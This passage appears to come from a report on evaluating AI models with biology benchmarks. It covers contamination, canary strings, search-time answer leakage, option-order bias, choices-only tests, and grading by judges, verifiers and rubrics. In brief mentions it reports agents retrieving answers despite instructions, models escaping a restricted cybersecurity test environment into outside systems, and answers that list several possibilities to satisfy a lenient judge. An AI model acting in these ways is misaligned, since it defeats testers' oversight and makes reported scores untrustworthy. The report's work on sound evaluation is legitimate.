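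Braun also tried to detect familiarity with test questions from a model's internal activity, but the method found no contamination even in models that researchers had deliberately trained on those questions. One result looked significant at first (*p* = 0.0075), but not after Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction the method relies on (*p* = 0.0745). A negative result from a detector like this can't rule out that a model has seen the test questions.

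Paraphrases are difficult for other statistical detectors too. In controlled trials on small open models, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that false alarms stayed within the planned limit in four of five runs for exact copies, but in only three of five for paraphrases and for exposure to answers alone. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detectors on models exposed to half of a benchmark's questions and found that later reinforcement learning, a part of modern training, concealed the exposure.

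### Marker strings

To help prevent and detect contamination, benchmark builders can put a canary in their files, which is a long random string that should not occur anywhere else. Developers can exclude any file containing the canary from training, and testers can check whether a model can complete it from its first few characters. A model that can do so has almost certainly trained on text that contained the canary.

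However, that text might not have been the benchmark, because someone could have copied the marker into a discussion of contamination or into a paper that used the benchmark without printing its answers. The opposite error, missing a model that has seen the benchmark, is probably more common, because the marker protects only the copies that still include it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which third parties had removed the marker. A model trained on one of these copies would have seen the questions, but the marker test would not detect it.

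### Private and reworded questions

A tester can also compare scores on public questions with scores on a private, held-out set. If a model gets 68% on the public questions and 60% on equally hard private ones, leaked answers may explain the difference. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. Its paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, also lists models released after the exam separately, because their developers had access to the public questions.

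It is difficult to make the public and private sets equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much lower pass rate on the private GeneBench-Pro set held by Artificial Analysis than on the 10 problems Li and Ho published, but the private problems seem to be harder, so the gap isn't clear evidence of contamination. A better design is to write one large pool of questions and choose at random which to publish. Even then, a gap of 8 percentage points between two sets of 200 questions each could easily be due to chance.

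Testing a company's model on private questions normally means sending them to the company's servers, so the questions stay private only if the tester is careful. Comparing scores on public and private questions also fails to detect contamination from source papers if both sets come from the same literature, because the model gains equally on both.

Rewording a question takes less work than altering the problem, as in the lac operon examples, because the original answer still holds. For instance, the transporter question could describe the surviving cells first and use another name for the drug. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model depended on the original wording, but it could also mean that the new version is less clear. If accuracy holds up, the tester has learned little about the other routes, since a model that remembers the paper can answer in any wording.

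### Questions newer than the model

Many developers report a training cutoff, the date after which nothing went into a model's training data. Questions based on later discoveries should avoid all three training routes. But the dates need checking, because many biologists post a preprint months before a journal publishes the paper, and the developer may have used newer material in the later stages of training.

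In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built a test from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. They looked for the earliest version of each study on preprint servers and publishers' sites, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. They also found that some databases report 1 January when the real date is missing.

Li and colleagues cite research showing that models told to forget what they learned after a certain date still use that knowledge, so it isn't enough to use older questions with that instruction.

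A drop in accuracy on newer questions doesn't prove contamination either, because research topics and vocabulary change over time. Braun describes a study in which a simple classifier could separate old texts from new ones without using the language model. If the newer questions cover less familiar subjects, a model that hasn't seen any of the answers will do worse on them too.

New questions also soon become less useful as tests, because the facts needed to answer them gradually enter the training data of newer models. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports a test of eleven models with their search tools removed. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require web browsing. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore rise from one generation of models to the next without any improvement in searching.

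### How DBench-Bio uses new papers

DBench-Bio, released in March 2026, collects new biology questions every month to keep the benchmark from going out of date. A program gathers abstracts from journals in the top quarter of their field by impact factor, a measure based on citations. The benchmark covers 12 fields, including cell biology, genetics, neuroscience and pharmacology. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes one question about each abstract's main finding, with a reference answer of a few short points. The questions ask whether or how one thing affects another and leave out exact numbers.

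A language model then scores each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 5 on relevance to the field, clarity, and coverage of the paper's central finding. The program keeps only pairs that score at least 4 for relevance and 5 for the other two. Three experts also scored 100 pairs, and the model's scores agreed with theirs well enough to pass a statistical test for replacing human markers. The first two monthly sets used abstracts from December 2025 and January 2026.

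The developers tested eleven models. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and six from Chinese companies (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2, Baichuan-M2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7). They also built agents that could search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for work published before the test period. A language model scored each response from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (correct and complete).

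On the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all the models that reason before answering scored above 90%. On DBench-Bio, every model's average mark was low. The drop can't be measured exactly, because MMLU-Pro scores are percentages of correct multiple-choice answers, while DBench-Bio scores are average marks for written answers. The GPT-5 family led in nearly every field, and all the models did worst in mathematical and computational biology. Gemini 3 Flash had a leading score on MMLU-Pro but did relatively poorly on the new findings in DBench-Bio.

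Simply attaching a PubMed search tool to GPT-5-Mini made little difference. Agents that planned and searched in several steps did better than the same model alone, and better still with a stronger underlying model. All these models are at least a generation old by late 2026, and the newest ones would probably score higher.

The developers conclude that current models rely heavily on memorisation and struggle to reason about new findings. They also suggest that contamination may have inflated the MMLU-Pro scores. The experiment can't show either of these things, though both may be true.

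One of the paper's own examples illustrates the problem. It asks how brusatol, a plant compound, slows the growth of stomach cancer. According to the reference answer, brusatol binds to the enzyme P4HA2 and causes the cell to break the enzyme down. Losing the enzyme reduces the cell's lactate production and, through several further steps, switches off a gene needed for cell division. The model instead suggested that brusatol blocks NRF2, a protein that protects cells from oxidative damage, along with other common cancer pathways.

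Nobody could work out P4HA2 from the question by reasoning alone. A human expert who had not read the paper would also have to guess, and might easily guess NRF2. The model scored low because it lacked a fact that nobody outside the research team knew until recently.

The marking may also be harsh. Another failed answer was about how melatonin reduces inflammation in certain brain cells. It included two of the effects in the reference answer, less NF-κB activity and more SIRT1, but the developers classed it as generic textbook knowledge.

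### Missing facts or weak reasoning

The simplest missing control is to run older papers through the same program. If models also score low on findings from 2022, the difficulty comes from the type of question or the marking. MMLU-Pro can't serve as this control because it has a different format and mostly tests established knowledge.

The tester also needs to give the model the evidence to distinguish missing facts from weak reasoning. For the brusatol question, the evidence would be the measurements showing which protein the compound binds to, what happens to lactate, and which genes change, but not the paper's abstract or discussion. The table shows two invented outcomes of this experiment.

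| What the model receives | Older papers | New papers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80% | 40% |
| Question and results, first outcome | 85% | 82% |
| Question and results, second outcome | 85% | 50% |

In the first outcome, the model interprets new results almost as well as old ones, so the original drop from 80% to 40% came mainly from missing facts. In the second, it has the evidence but often draws the wrong conclusion. Much of its 85% score on the older papers then probably comes from memory, if people who know neither set of papers find both equally difficult.

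BioStudyBench includes a control of this kind, but its 25 tasks concern statistical links in public health data and similar sources, not mechanisms as in DBench-Bio. In one condition, the model gets only the question and must predict the result. In the other, it can download the data, run an analysis and search literature published before the study. An answer passes if the estimate falls within the original study's 95% confidence interval or, for some findings, if the direction and statistical significance match the study's.

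Access to data and tools raised the average pass rate of eight models by 47 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra rose from 50.7% to 94.7%, and Qwen3.8 27B, the weakest model with data, from 24.0% to 56.0%. On these tasks, the best models seem to have lacked the evidence more than the ability to analyse it. However, the models given data also received related papers, so some of the gain may come from looking up facts.

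Before choosing the 25 tasks, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 new papers. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those in which the researchers detected an effect. Researchers often study links they already have reason to expect, so a well-informed guess is often right.

The 83% excludes null findings, which the model would get wrong if it always predicted an effect. In that case, if three in ten findings were null, its overall accuracy would be about 58%. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of any test that asks only whether something goes up or down. A question can be easy to guess even if it is newer than the model, and the only way to find out is to run the model without the evidence.

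### Answers found during the test

A recent training cutoff doesn't protect a benchmark from an agent with web search, because the agent may find the answers online. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI demonstrated this in 2025 with three search agents made by Perplexity. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of the pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

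All three agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 4.2%. In some cases, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

Questions with leaked answers might simply be easier, so Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since these questions made up only 3.4% of the exam, the drop changes the overall score by at most about half a percentage point, though that could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

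The true rate of leakage was probably higher, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name and would have missed an answer on a blog or in a paper. When the team limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell but stayed well above those without search. So some of the benefit of search came from newer pages, which may include copied answers, and much of it came from older ones. Scores on GPQA hardly changed under any restriction. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools couldn't read them.

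A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and biological questions. The MMLU questions come from six subjects, including college biology, anatomy and medical genetics. Another model then judged whether any page the agent had visited gave the answer.

| Questions | Number | Answer found online | Score without web search | Score with web search |
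|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medicine and biology | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biomedical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and many websites reproduce its questions. When the agent had found the answer to a question, it got about 95% right. Its usual rate without search was 72.5%. If it would have scored the same on these questions without finding the answers, then finding them explains about 5 of the 15 points it gained from searching.

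Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high for copied answers alone, because the judge found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. Web search raised the agent's score by more than 9 points, so most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as useful background information or leaks that the judge missed. The judge caught 83% of the leaks in a sample that people had also checked.

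A high leak rate doesn't always mean a much higher score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Another agent in the study, Valyu, had no detected leaks on the same 100 questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a set of questions written from PubMed abstracts. Restricting a search tool to scientific papers keeps out exam websites, but the tool can still find the source papers, which often contain the answers to biology questions.

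### Keeping answers out of an agent's reach

The first step is to run the test with and without search. Search has to stay on if the test measures the ability to find papers, as parts of LABBench2 do. For a test of reasoning, the score without search is easier to interpret. A tester who wants to measure both abilities can give every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

Telling agents not to look up the answer is not enough. Li and colleagues cite a study in which agents retrieved the published conclusion anyway. They let their own agents download data only from approved sites, and the agents' search tools hide the original study, later papers that cite it, and everything else dated after the cutoff. Data repositories need the same care. In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic lets agents use public biological databases, so if a dataset's record is public, an agent could in principle find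 a description of the samples it is supposed to identify.

Testers should also save the agent's searches and the pages it opened, then check them for the question, the answer and the source paper. They need to do this for every run, because one agent may find many of a benchmark's answers while another finds none. Technical barriers can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and into outside computer systems.

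Published scores rarely come with enough information to judge whether the model has seen the answers. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents that report or describe AI evaluations, and none of the documents addressed every route by which answers can leak. They suggest that testers state what they did about each route and write "unknown" where they can't tell. Testers outside the company that made a closed model will often have to write "unknown" because they haven't seen its training data.

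## How the answer format and the grader change the score

The score depends on whether the model picks from a list or writes its own answer, and on how the tester marks the reply, even when the answer key is sound and the model has never seen the questions. Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but also the most likely to give credit for something other than knowing the answer.

### What guessing adds

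With *n* options instead of four, the earlier formula for blind guessing becomes *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, where *s* is the expected score and *k* the fraction of answers the model knows. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 60% on four-option questions means it knows about 47% of the answers, or (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75. On a 200-question test, it knows about 93 answers and guesses the other 107, getting about 27 of them right. The same 60% score means it knows 20% of the answers with two options, 50% with five and 56% with ten, so testers should correct for guessing before comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options.

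The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, which is seldom true. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions and can always rule out two options when it doesn't know the answer. It then guesses right half the time, so it knows only 20% of the answers. If it can rule out only one option, it knows 40%. The formula gives 47% in both cases. Ruling out options can take real knowledge of biology, but an open question in a laboratory doesn't come with three wrong answers to rule out.

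Guessing matters most when scores are low. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, both below that figure, which is possible because the organisers had removed questions that models answered correctly. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

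Some benchmarks make guessing harder by asking for every correct statement in a list, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

### The order of the options

Many models favour a particular letter or position when they are unsure. Suppose a model knows the answers to 140 out of 200 four-option questions and picks C for the other 60. If the correct answers to those 60 are spread evenly across the four options, it gets 15 of them right and scores 77.5%. If C is correct for 24 of them, it scores 82%.

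*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by placing the correct answer at A in every MMLU question, then at B, C and D, and comparing the four scores. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores, in percentage points, for four of the paper's eight models. None of these runs used extended reasoning, though in two of the columns the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

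| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The worst result was a drop of 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. It came from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answering directly after seeing five sample questions with answers. The gap nearly disappeared in DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning switched on. Most leading models of late 2026 reason before answering, so option order probably matters little for them in English. But the evidence for reasoning models comes from only two DeepSeek systems, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so it is worth checking the effect again when translating a test.

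Counting how often a model picks each letter can miss answers that depend on the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* separates how often answers change when the options are reordered from which letters the new answers favor. Suppose two models each change their answer to 20 of 100 questions when the options move. One always switches to A, while the other's new answers are spread evenly over the letters. The letter counts would reveal a problem only in the first model, although both are equally unreliable.

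*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) also describes two common remedies. A tester can divide the probability the model gives each letter by an estimate of how much it favours that letter in general. Or the tester can ask each question twice, reversing the options the second time, then multiply each option's two probabilities and pick the option with the largest product. Both remedies need the model's probabilities, which commercial services rarely reveal. For those services, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that the only workable remedy is to reorder the options and ask again.

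*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of a US law school admission test, uses a check that would work just as well in biology. The tester shuffles the answer options once, gives every model the same shuffled version, and compares each model's results on the original and shuffled versions question by question. The comparison uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose mark changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, there is no sign of an order effect, but counts of 25 and 5 would be a sign of one. As with reworded questions, it helps to run the original version twice.

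### Answering with the question hidden

In a choices-only test, the tester shows the model the options without the question. A score above chance means that the options contain clues to the correct answer. For example, one biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The correct option stands out because it lists six structures, while each of the nine wrong ones lists three.

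In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such clues because they wanted to know whether language models trained on data without text related to biological threats really lacked that knowledge. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 four-option questions on topics that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

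Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. Three language models that were given only the options, without the questions, scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from chance. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared only about 180, so their correct answers evidently came from many of the same clues or the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

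| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Lightly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Corrected for guessing, the unfiltered model's score is 37% on the full test but only 24% on the robust version. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole difference. Applying the stronger filter to the training data lowered the score by 24 points on the questions removed to make the robust version, but by only 8.5 points on the remaining ones. If the removed questions had depended only on clues such as length, a loss of knowledge should hardly have affected the score on them. Many of them seem to test knowledge as well, perhaps because a model with knowledge of the field can identify which option is a true statement. The robust version therefore probably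 has harder questions as well as fewer shortcuts.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found similar behaviour by reading what models wrote while working from the options alone. All twelve models beat chance on three benchmarks, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning relied on superficial clues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

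Like any model's explanation, this written reasoning is only weak evidence of how the models chose their answers. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. But their main point seems right. A high choices-only score is a reason to inspect the options, though some of the questions behind it may still be good.

Inspecting a question can reveal a flaw that is easy to fix. One example asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The correct option, a car engine, is the only one not found in a kitchen, and a model chose it for that reason without seeing the question. Replacing the engine with a gas stove removed this shortcut.

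Prompting a model with only the answer options can also miss clues that a model could learn to use. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Before this training, it had scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and machine-written options seem easier to tell apart from the correct ones. These results don't show that a model uses the clues when it can also see the question.

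### The same questions without options

Removing the answer options measures their effect more directly. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A judge model then compares this answer with the official one.

Many multiple-choice questions can't be asked without their answer options. "Which of the following is most likely?" makes no sense without a list, and other questions have several good answers, only one of which is listed. Two of the researchers went through GPQA Diamond and a sample of MMLU-Pro to find questions that were specific enough and had a single answer. They kept 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro.

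On the retained GPQA questions, scores fell by more than 20% across the 17 models without the answer options, and the best model scored only 60%. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings, while some openly available models that had done well on multiple choice dropped. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect on a model that now scores 96% with the options could be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that GPQA Diamond could distinguish between models for longer if testers stopped showing the options.

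Options also help a model correct its own mistakes. In the carrier problem, a model that makes an arithmetic slip and gets 0.63 will probably choose 2/3 from the list. Without the list, it answers 0.63 and gets no credit. Chandak and colleagues saw that models typically solved the question first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if their answer was not listed. This made the multiple-choice replies longer, so answer matching cost no more overall, even with the judge included.

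To compare marking methods, the researchers needed a measure of agreement that allows for luck. They used Scott's π, which is

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two markers agree on 90 of 100 answers and each accepts 70, then *P*ₑ = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and π = 0.32/0.42, or 0.76. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

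The first comparison used mathematics problems, because a program can reliably check written answers to them. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve each problem.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Options scored by probability, without listing them in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately and must get all of them right | 0.43 |
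| Written answer, DeepSeek-V3 as judge without the official answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the official one by the very small Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Written answer, matched to the official one by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

The comparison somewhat favours answer matching because its standard is the model's written answer, which answer matching also marks, while multiple choice marks a different reply to an easier task. The low figure for multiple choice means it is a poor guide to what a model can produce unaided, which is usually what a biologist needs to know.

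O'Brien and colleagues used a method close to the weakest one in the table for their second test. They adapted 1,076 of the WMDP questions so that the model never saw the options together, and took as its answer the option to which it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. This is reasonable for small models that have not been trained to write long answers, but it leaves out the reasoning of a model that reasons before it answers.

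### LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues dropped multiple-choice options on a larger scale in LABBench2, where nearly all tasks require a written answer, a sequence or a plan.

| Part | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | 168 | find a research paper and answer from its full text |
| PatentQA | 121 | find a patent and answer from it |
| TrialQA | 120 | find a clinical trial and answer from its record |
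| SourceQuality | 150 | explain why experts excluded a study from a review |
| SuppQA2 | 125 | find information in a paper's supplementary files |
| DbQA2 | 86 | look up an entry in a biological database |
| FigQA2 | 303 | read a figure |
| TableQA2 | 300 | read a table |
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | find the error in a laboratory protocol |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | analyse or design DNA and protein sequences |
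| CloningQA | 14 | plan a complete DNA cloning experiment |

The total of 1,912 counts each figure and table question three times, so there are about 1,500 distinct questions. In one version the model receives an image of the figure, in another it receives the whole paper, and in the third it has to find the paper itself. The sequence and cloning tasks have similar variants, in which the sequence is in the prompt, in a file, or left for the model to retrieve.

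Biology PhDs and PhD students wrote most of the literature questions. They had to make sure that each question could be answered only from its intended source. For the database questions, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify the databases that 1,000 recent preprints relied on, then added suggestions from experts, for a total of 43 sources. For the protocol questions, experts took a working protocol and added an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature. Some of the protocols were unpublished, which reduces the chance that a model has memorized the correct version.

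Losing the chance to guess blindly among the options cannot by itself explain the drop of 26 to 46 percentage points from LAB-Bench. With four options, blind guessing adds (1 − *s*)/3 to the share of answers a model knows, where *s* is its multiple-choice score. This is 10 points for a model scoring 70%, and at most 25 points for any model. Models could gain more from the options by eliminating wrong answers or using clues in the wording.

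The rest of the drop must come largely from harder tasks. The questions are mostly new, the protocols are longer, and the database questions ask for more obscure entries. The cloning questions now require the entire plan for an experiment instead of one narrow point, and many literature questions begin with a search. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to all the changes together, and the overall scores don't separate their effects. A cleaner test of format would have each model answer both versions of the LitQA3 questions that they carried over from LAB-Bench and reworded for a written answer.

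The variants within LABBench2 are better evidence, because the question stays the same and only the way the model gets the material changes. Accuracy on figures and tables fell when the model received the whole paper instead of an image, and fell again when it had to find the paper. Models did about equally well on sequence tasks with the sequence in the prompt or in a file, but very badly when they had to retrieve it. On the cloning tasks, where sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more, some models with tools did better with files than with the sequence in the prompt. A single overall score on the sequence tasks can therefore reflect a model's ability to fetch a record more than its grasp of molecular biology.

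The format can also cause failures unrelated to the model's ability in biology. GPT-5.2 Pro scored lower on the file versions because it could not accept the necessary file types through OpenAI's API.

### Choosing a grader

When a model writes its own answers, the tester has to decide how to mark them. The four usual methods suit different kinds of answer.

| Grader | Suits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
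| Exact match | a letter, a number or a fixed name | rejects a correct answer in another form |
| Model judge | a short answer with one correct meaning | accepts a vague or wrong answer |
| Verifier | a design that a program can test | accepts a design that fails for a reason the program ignores |
| Rubric | a long answer with several parts | rewards coverage and hides a central error |

Exact match takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but biology has too many synonyms for it to work well outside multiple choice. If the key lists the gene TP53, a program that compares text will reject "p53", the usual name of its protein, even where the question makes the meaning obvious. Testers can add synonyms to the key and allow a margin on numbers. Chandak and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 1%.

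### Model judges and their errors

A model judge makes far fewer mistakes when it is given the official answer. Without it, the judge has to solve the question itself and tends to accept a fluent answer containing a mistake it would have made too. Chandak and colleagues compared judges with human markers on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Given the official answer, recent models agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without it, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. However, a judge that is given the official answer will repeat any error in it.

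Lenient judging helps weak models most. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, and the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of its wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *g* of its right ones, the observed score is

*a*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If a grader marks 10% of wrong answers as right and 2% of right answers as wrong, a model that is right half the time scores 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 89%. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 35.

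The score also depends on the judge's instructions. In answer matching, a response counts as a match if it covers everything in the official answer, even if it adds other possibilities. A model could exploit this by listing several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. LABBench2 guards against it in its protocol questions by telling the model to name a single important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

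Judge models can also refuse to mark biology answers. Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI tests, lists a June 2026 rerun of parts of LABBench2 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked answers by GPT-5.2. The judge refused to mark 9 of the 168 literature answers and 2 of the 125 protocol answers. The reported scores exclude these answers, so the literature score of 79.9% is 127 of 159. That score would be 75.6% if all nine unmarked answers were wrong and 81.0% if all were right. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by having a person mark the answers that the judge refuses.

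The rerun was otherwise reassuring. In the six settings it tried, its scores were within four points of those Laurent and colleagues had reported.

Checking a judge by hand doesn't take long if the tester samples accepted and rejected answers separately. Suppose the judge accepts 120 of 200 answers, for a score of 60%. An expert reads 40 of the accepted answers and finds four wrong, then reads 40 of the rejected ones and finds one right. The estimated number of correct answers is 90% of 120 plus 2.5% of 80, which is 110, so a better estimate of the score is 55%. If the four wrong answers have something in common, it is better still to fix the judge's instructions and mark all the answers again.

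### Simulating the experiment

Some tasks, such as designing primers for PCR, have too many correct answers for any key to list. PCR is the reaction that laboratories use to copy a chosen stretch of DNA, and primers are short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of the stretch and mark where copying starts. Laurent and colleagues grade this task with a verifier, a program that simulates PCR with the primers the model designed.

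Suppose the task is to copy letters 201 to 800 of a 1,000-letter sequence. One model designs primers that attach at letters 181–200 and 801–820, giving a 640-letter copy. Another chooses 150–169 and 830–849, giving a 700-letter copy. Both copies contain the whole target, but a grader that requires an exact match to the first pair would fail the second. A confident description of either pair might sway a model judge. The verifier finds where each primer fits, checks that the two face each other, and simulates the reaction to determine what it would produce. If a model reports the right positions but writes one primer backwards, the simulation produces no copy and the answer fails.

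In the cloning tasks, the model writes its reagents and steps in a simple formal language, and a program checks each component and then the whole plan. Such programs are the most objective graders for this kind of work, but a sound plan with a mistake in the formal language may fail, and a program tests only what its developer thought to include. For example, primers in a real tube can stick to each other or copy an unintended part of the genome. A simulation that leaves this out will pass primers that don't work.

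A low score from a verifier may also reflect refusals more than bad designs. In the rerun, GPT-5.2 scored 28.6% on cloning (4 of 14 tasks), but it had declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, so it succeeded on roughly half of those it attempted. Fourteen tasks are also too few for a precise score.

### Rubrics, partial credit and pass marks

No program can test advice on which drug target to pursue, and a single official answer is rarely enough to grade it. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI published in June 2026, grades such advice with rubrics. Each of its 750 tasks has about 25 criteria, each worth points, and there are 19,020 criteria in total. The 173 scientists who wrote them have doctorates and at least two years of experience in industry. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks and agreed in about 97% of their ratings that a task was a strong test item.

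In OpenAI's LifeSciBench, the model answers each task once, with web browsing allowed, and an automated grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The model's score on a task is the points it earned divided by the points available, and it passes if it scores 70% or more. The paper reports both the average score and the share of tasks passed.

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
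| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The two measures rank the models in the same order but show different gaps between them. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, leads GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on one and 10 on the other. The measure used also affects how to read the 60.3% that OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Astra in September, which would be a small improvement over GPT-Rosalind if it is an average score but a very large one if it is a pass rate.

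In an invented example of how the measures can diverge, a laboratory asks whether a Western blot shows that a drug raises the level of a protein, and what to do next. The treated sample has the darker band, but its loading control is darker too, because someone loaded twice as much material. The rubric has five criteria worth 20 points in total, and an answer needs 14 to pass.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
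|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the treated band is darker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes that the treated lane holds twice as much material | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concludes that the blot does not show an increase | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Says that the experiment needs repeats | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends a new blot with equal loading | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |

Answer A fails even though its interpretation of the blot is correct. Answer B mentions the unequal loading but still concludes that the drug works, and it passes because it includes good advice about what to do next. If the correct conclusion is essential, the rubric should require it for a pass, whatever the total score.

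Averages over many tasks can mislead in a similar way. A model that earns 65% on each of ten tasks averages 65% but passes none. A second model that earns full marks on five and 20% on the other five averages 60% but passes half. The second is more useful to a laboratory that can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, while the first might be better for a scientist who only wants ideas to build on. GPT-Rosalind often behaved like the first. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed fewer than one attempt in five.

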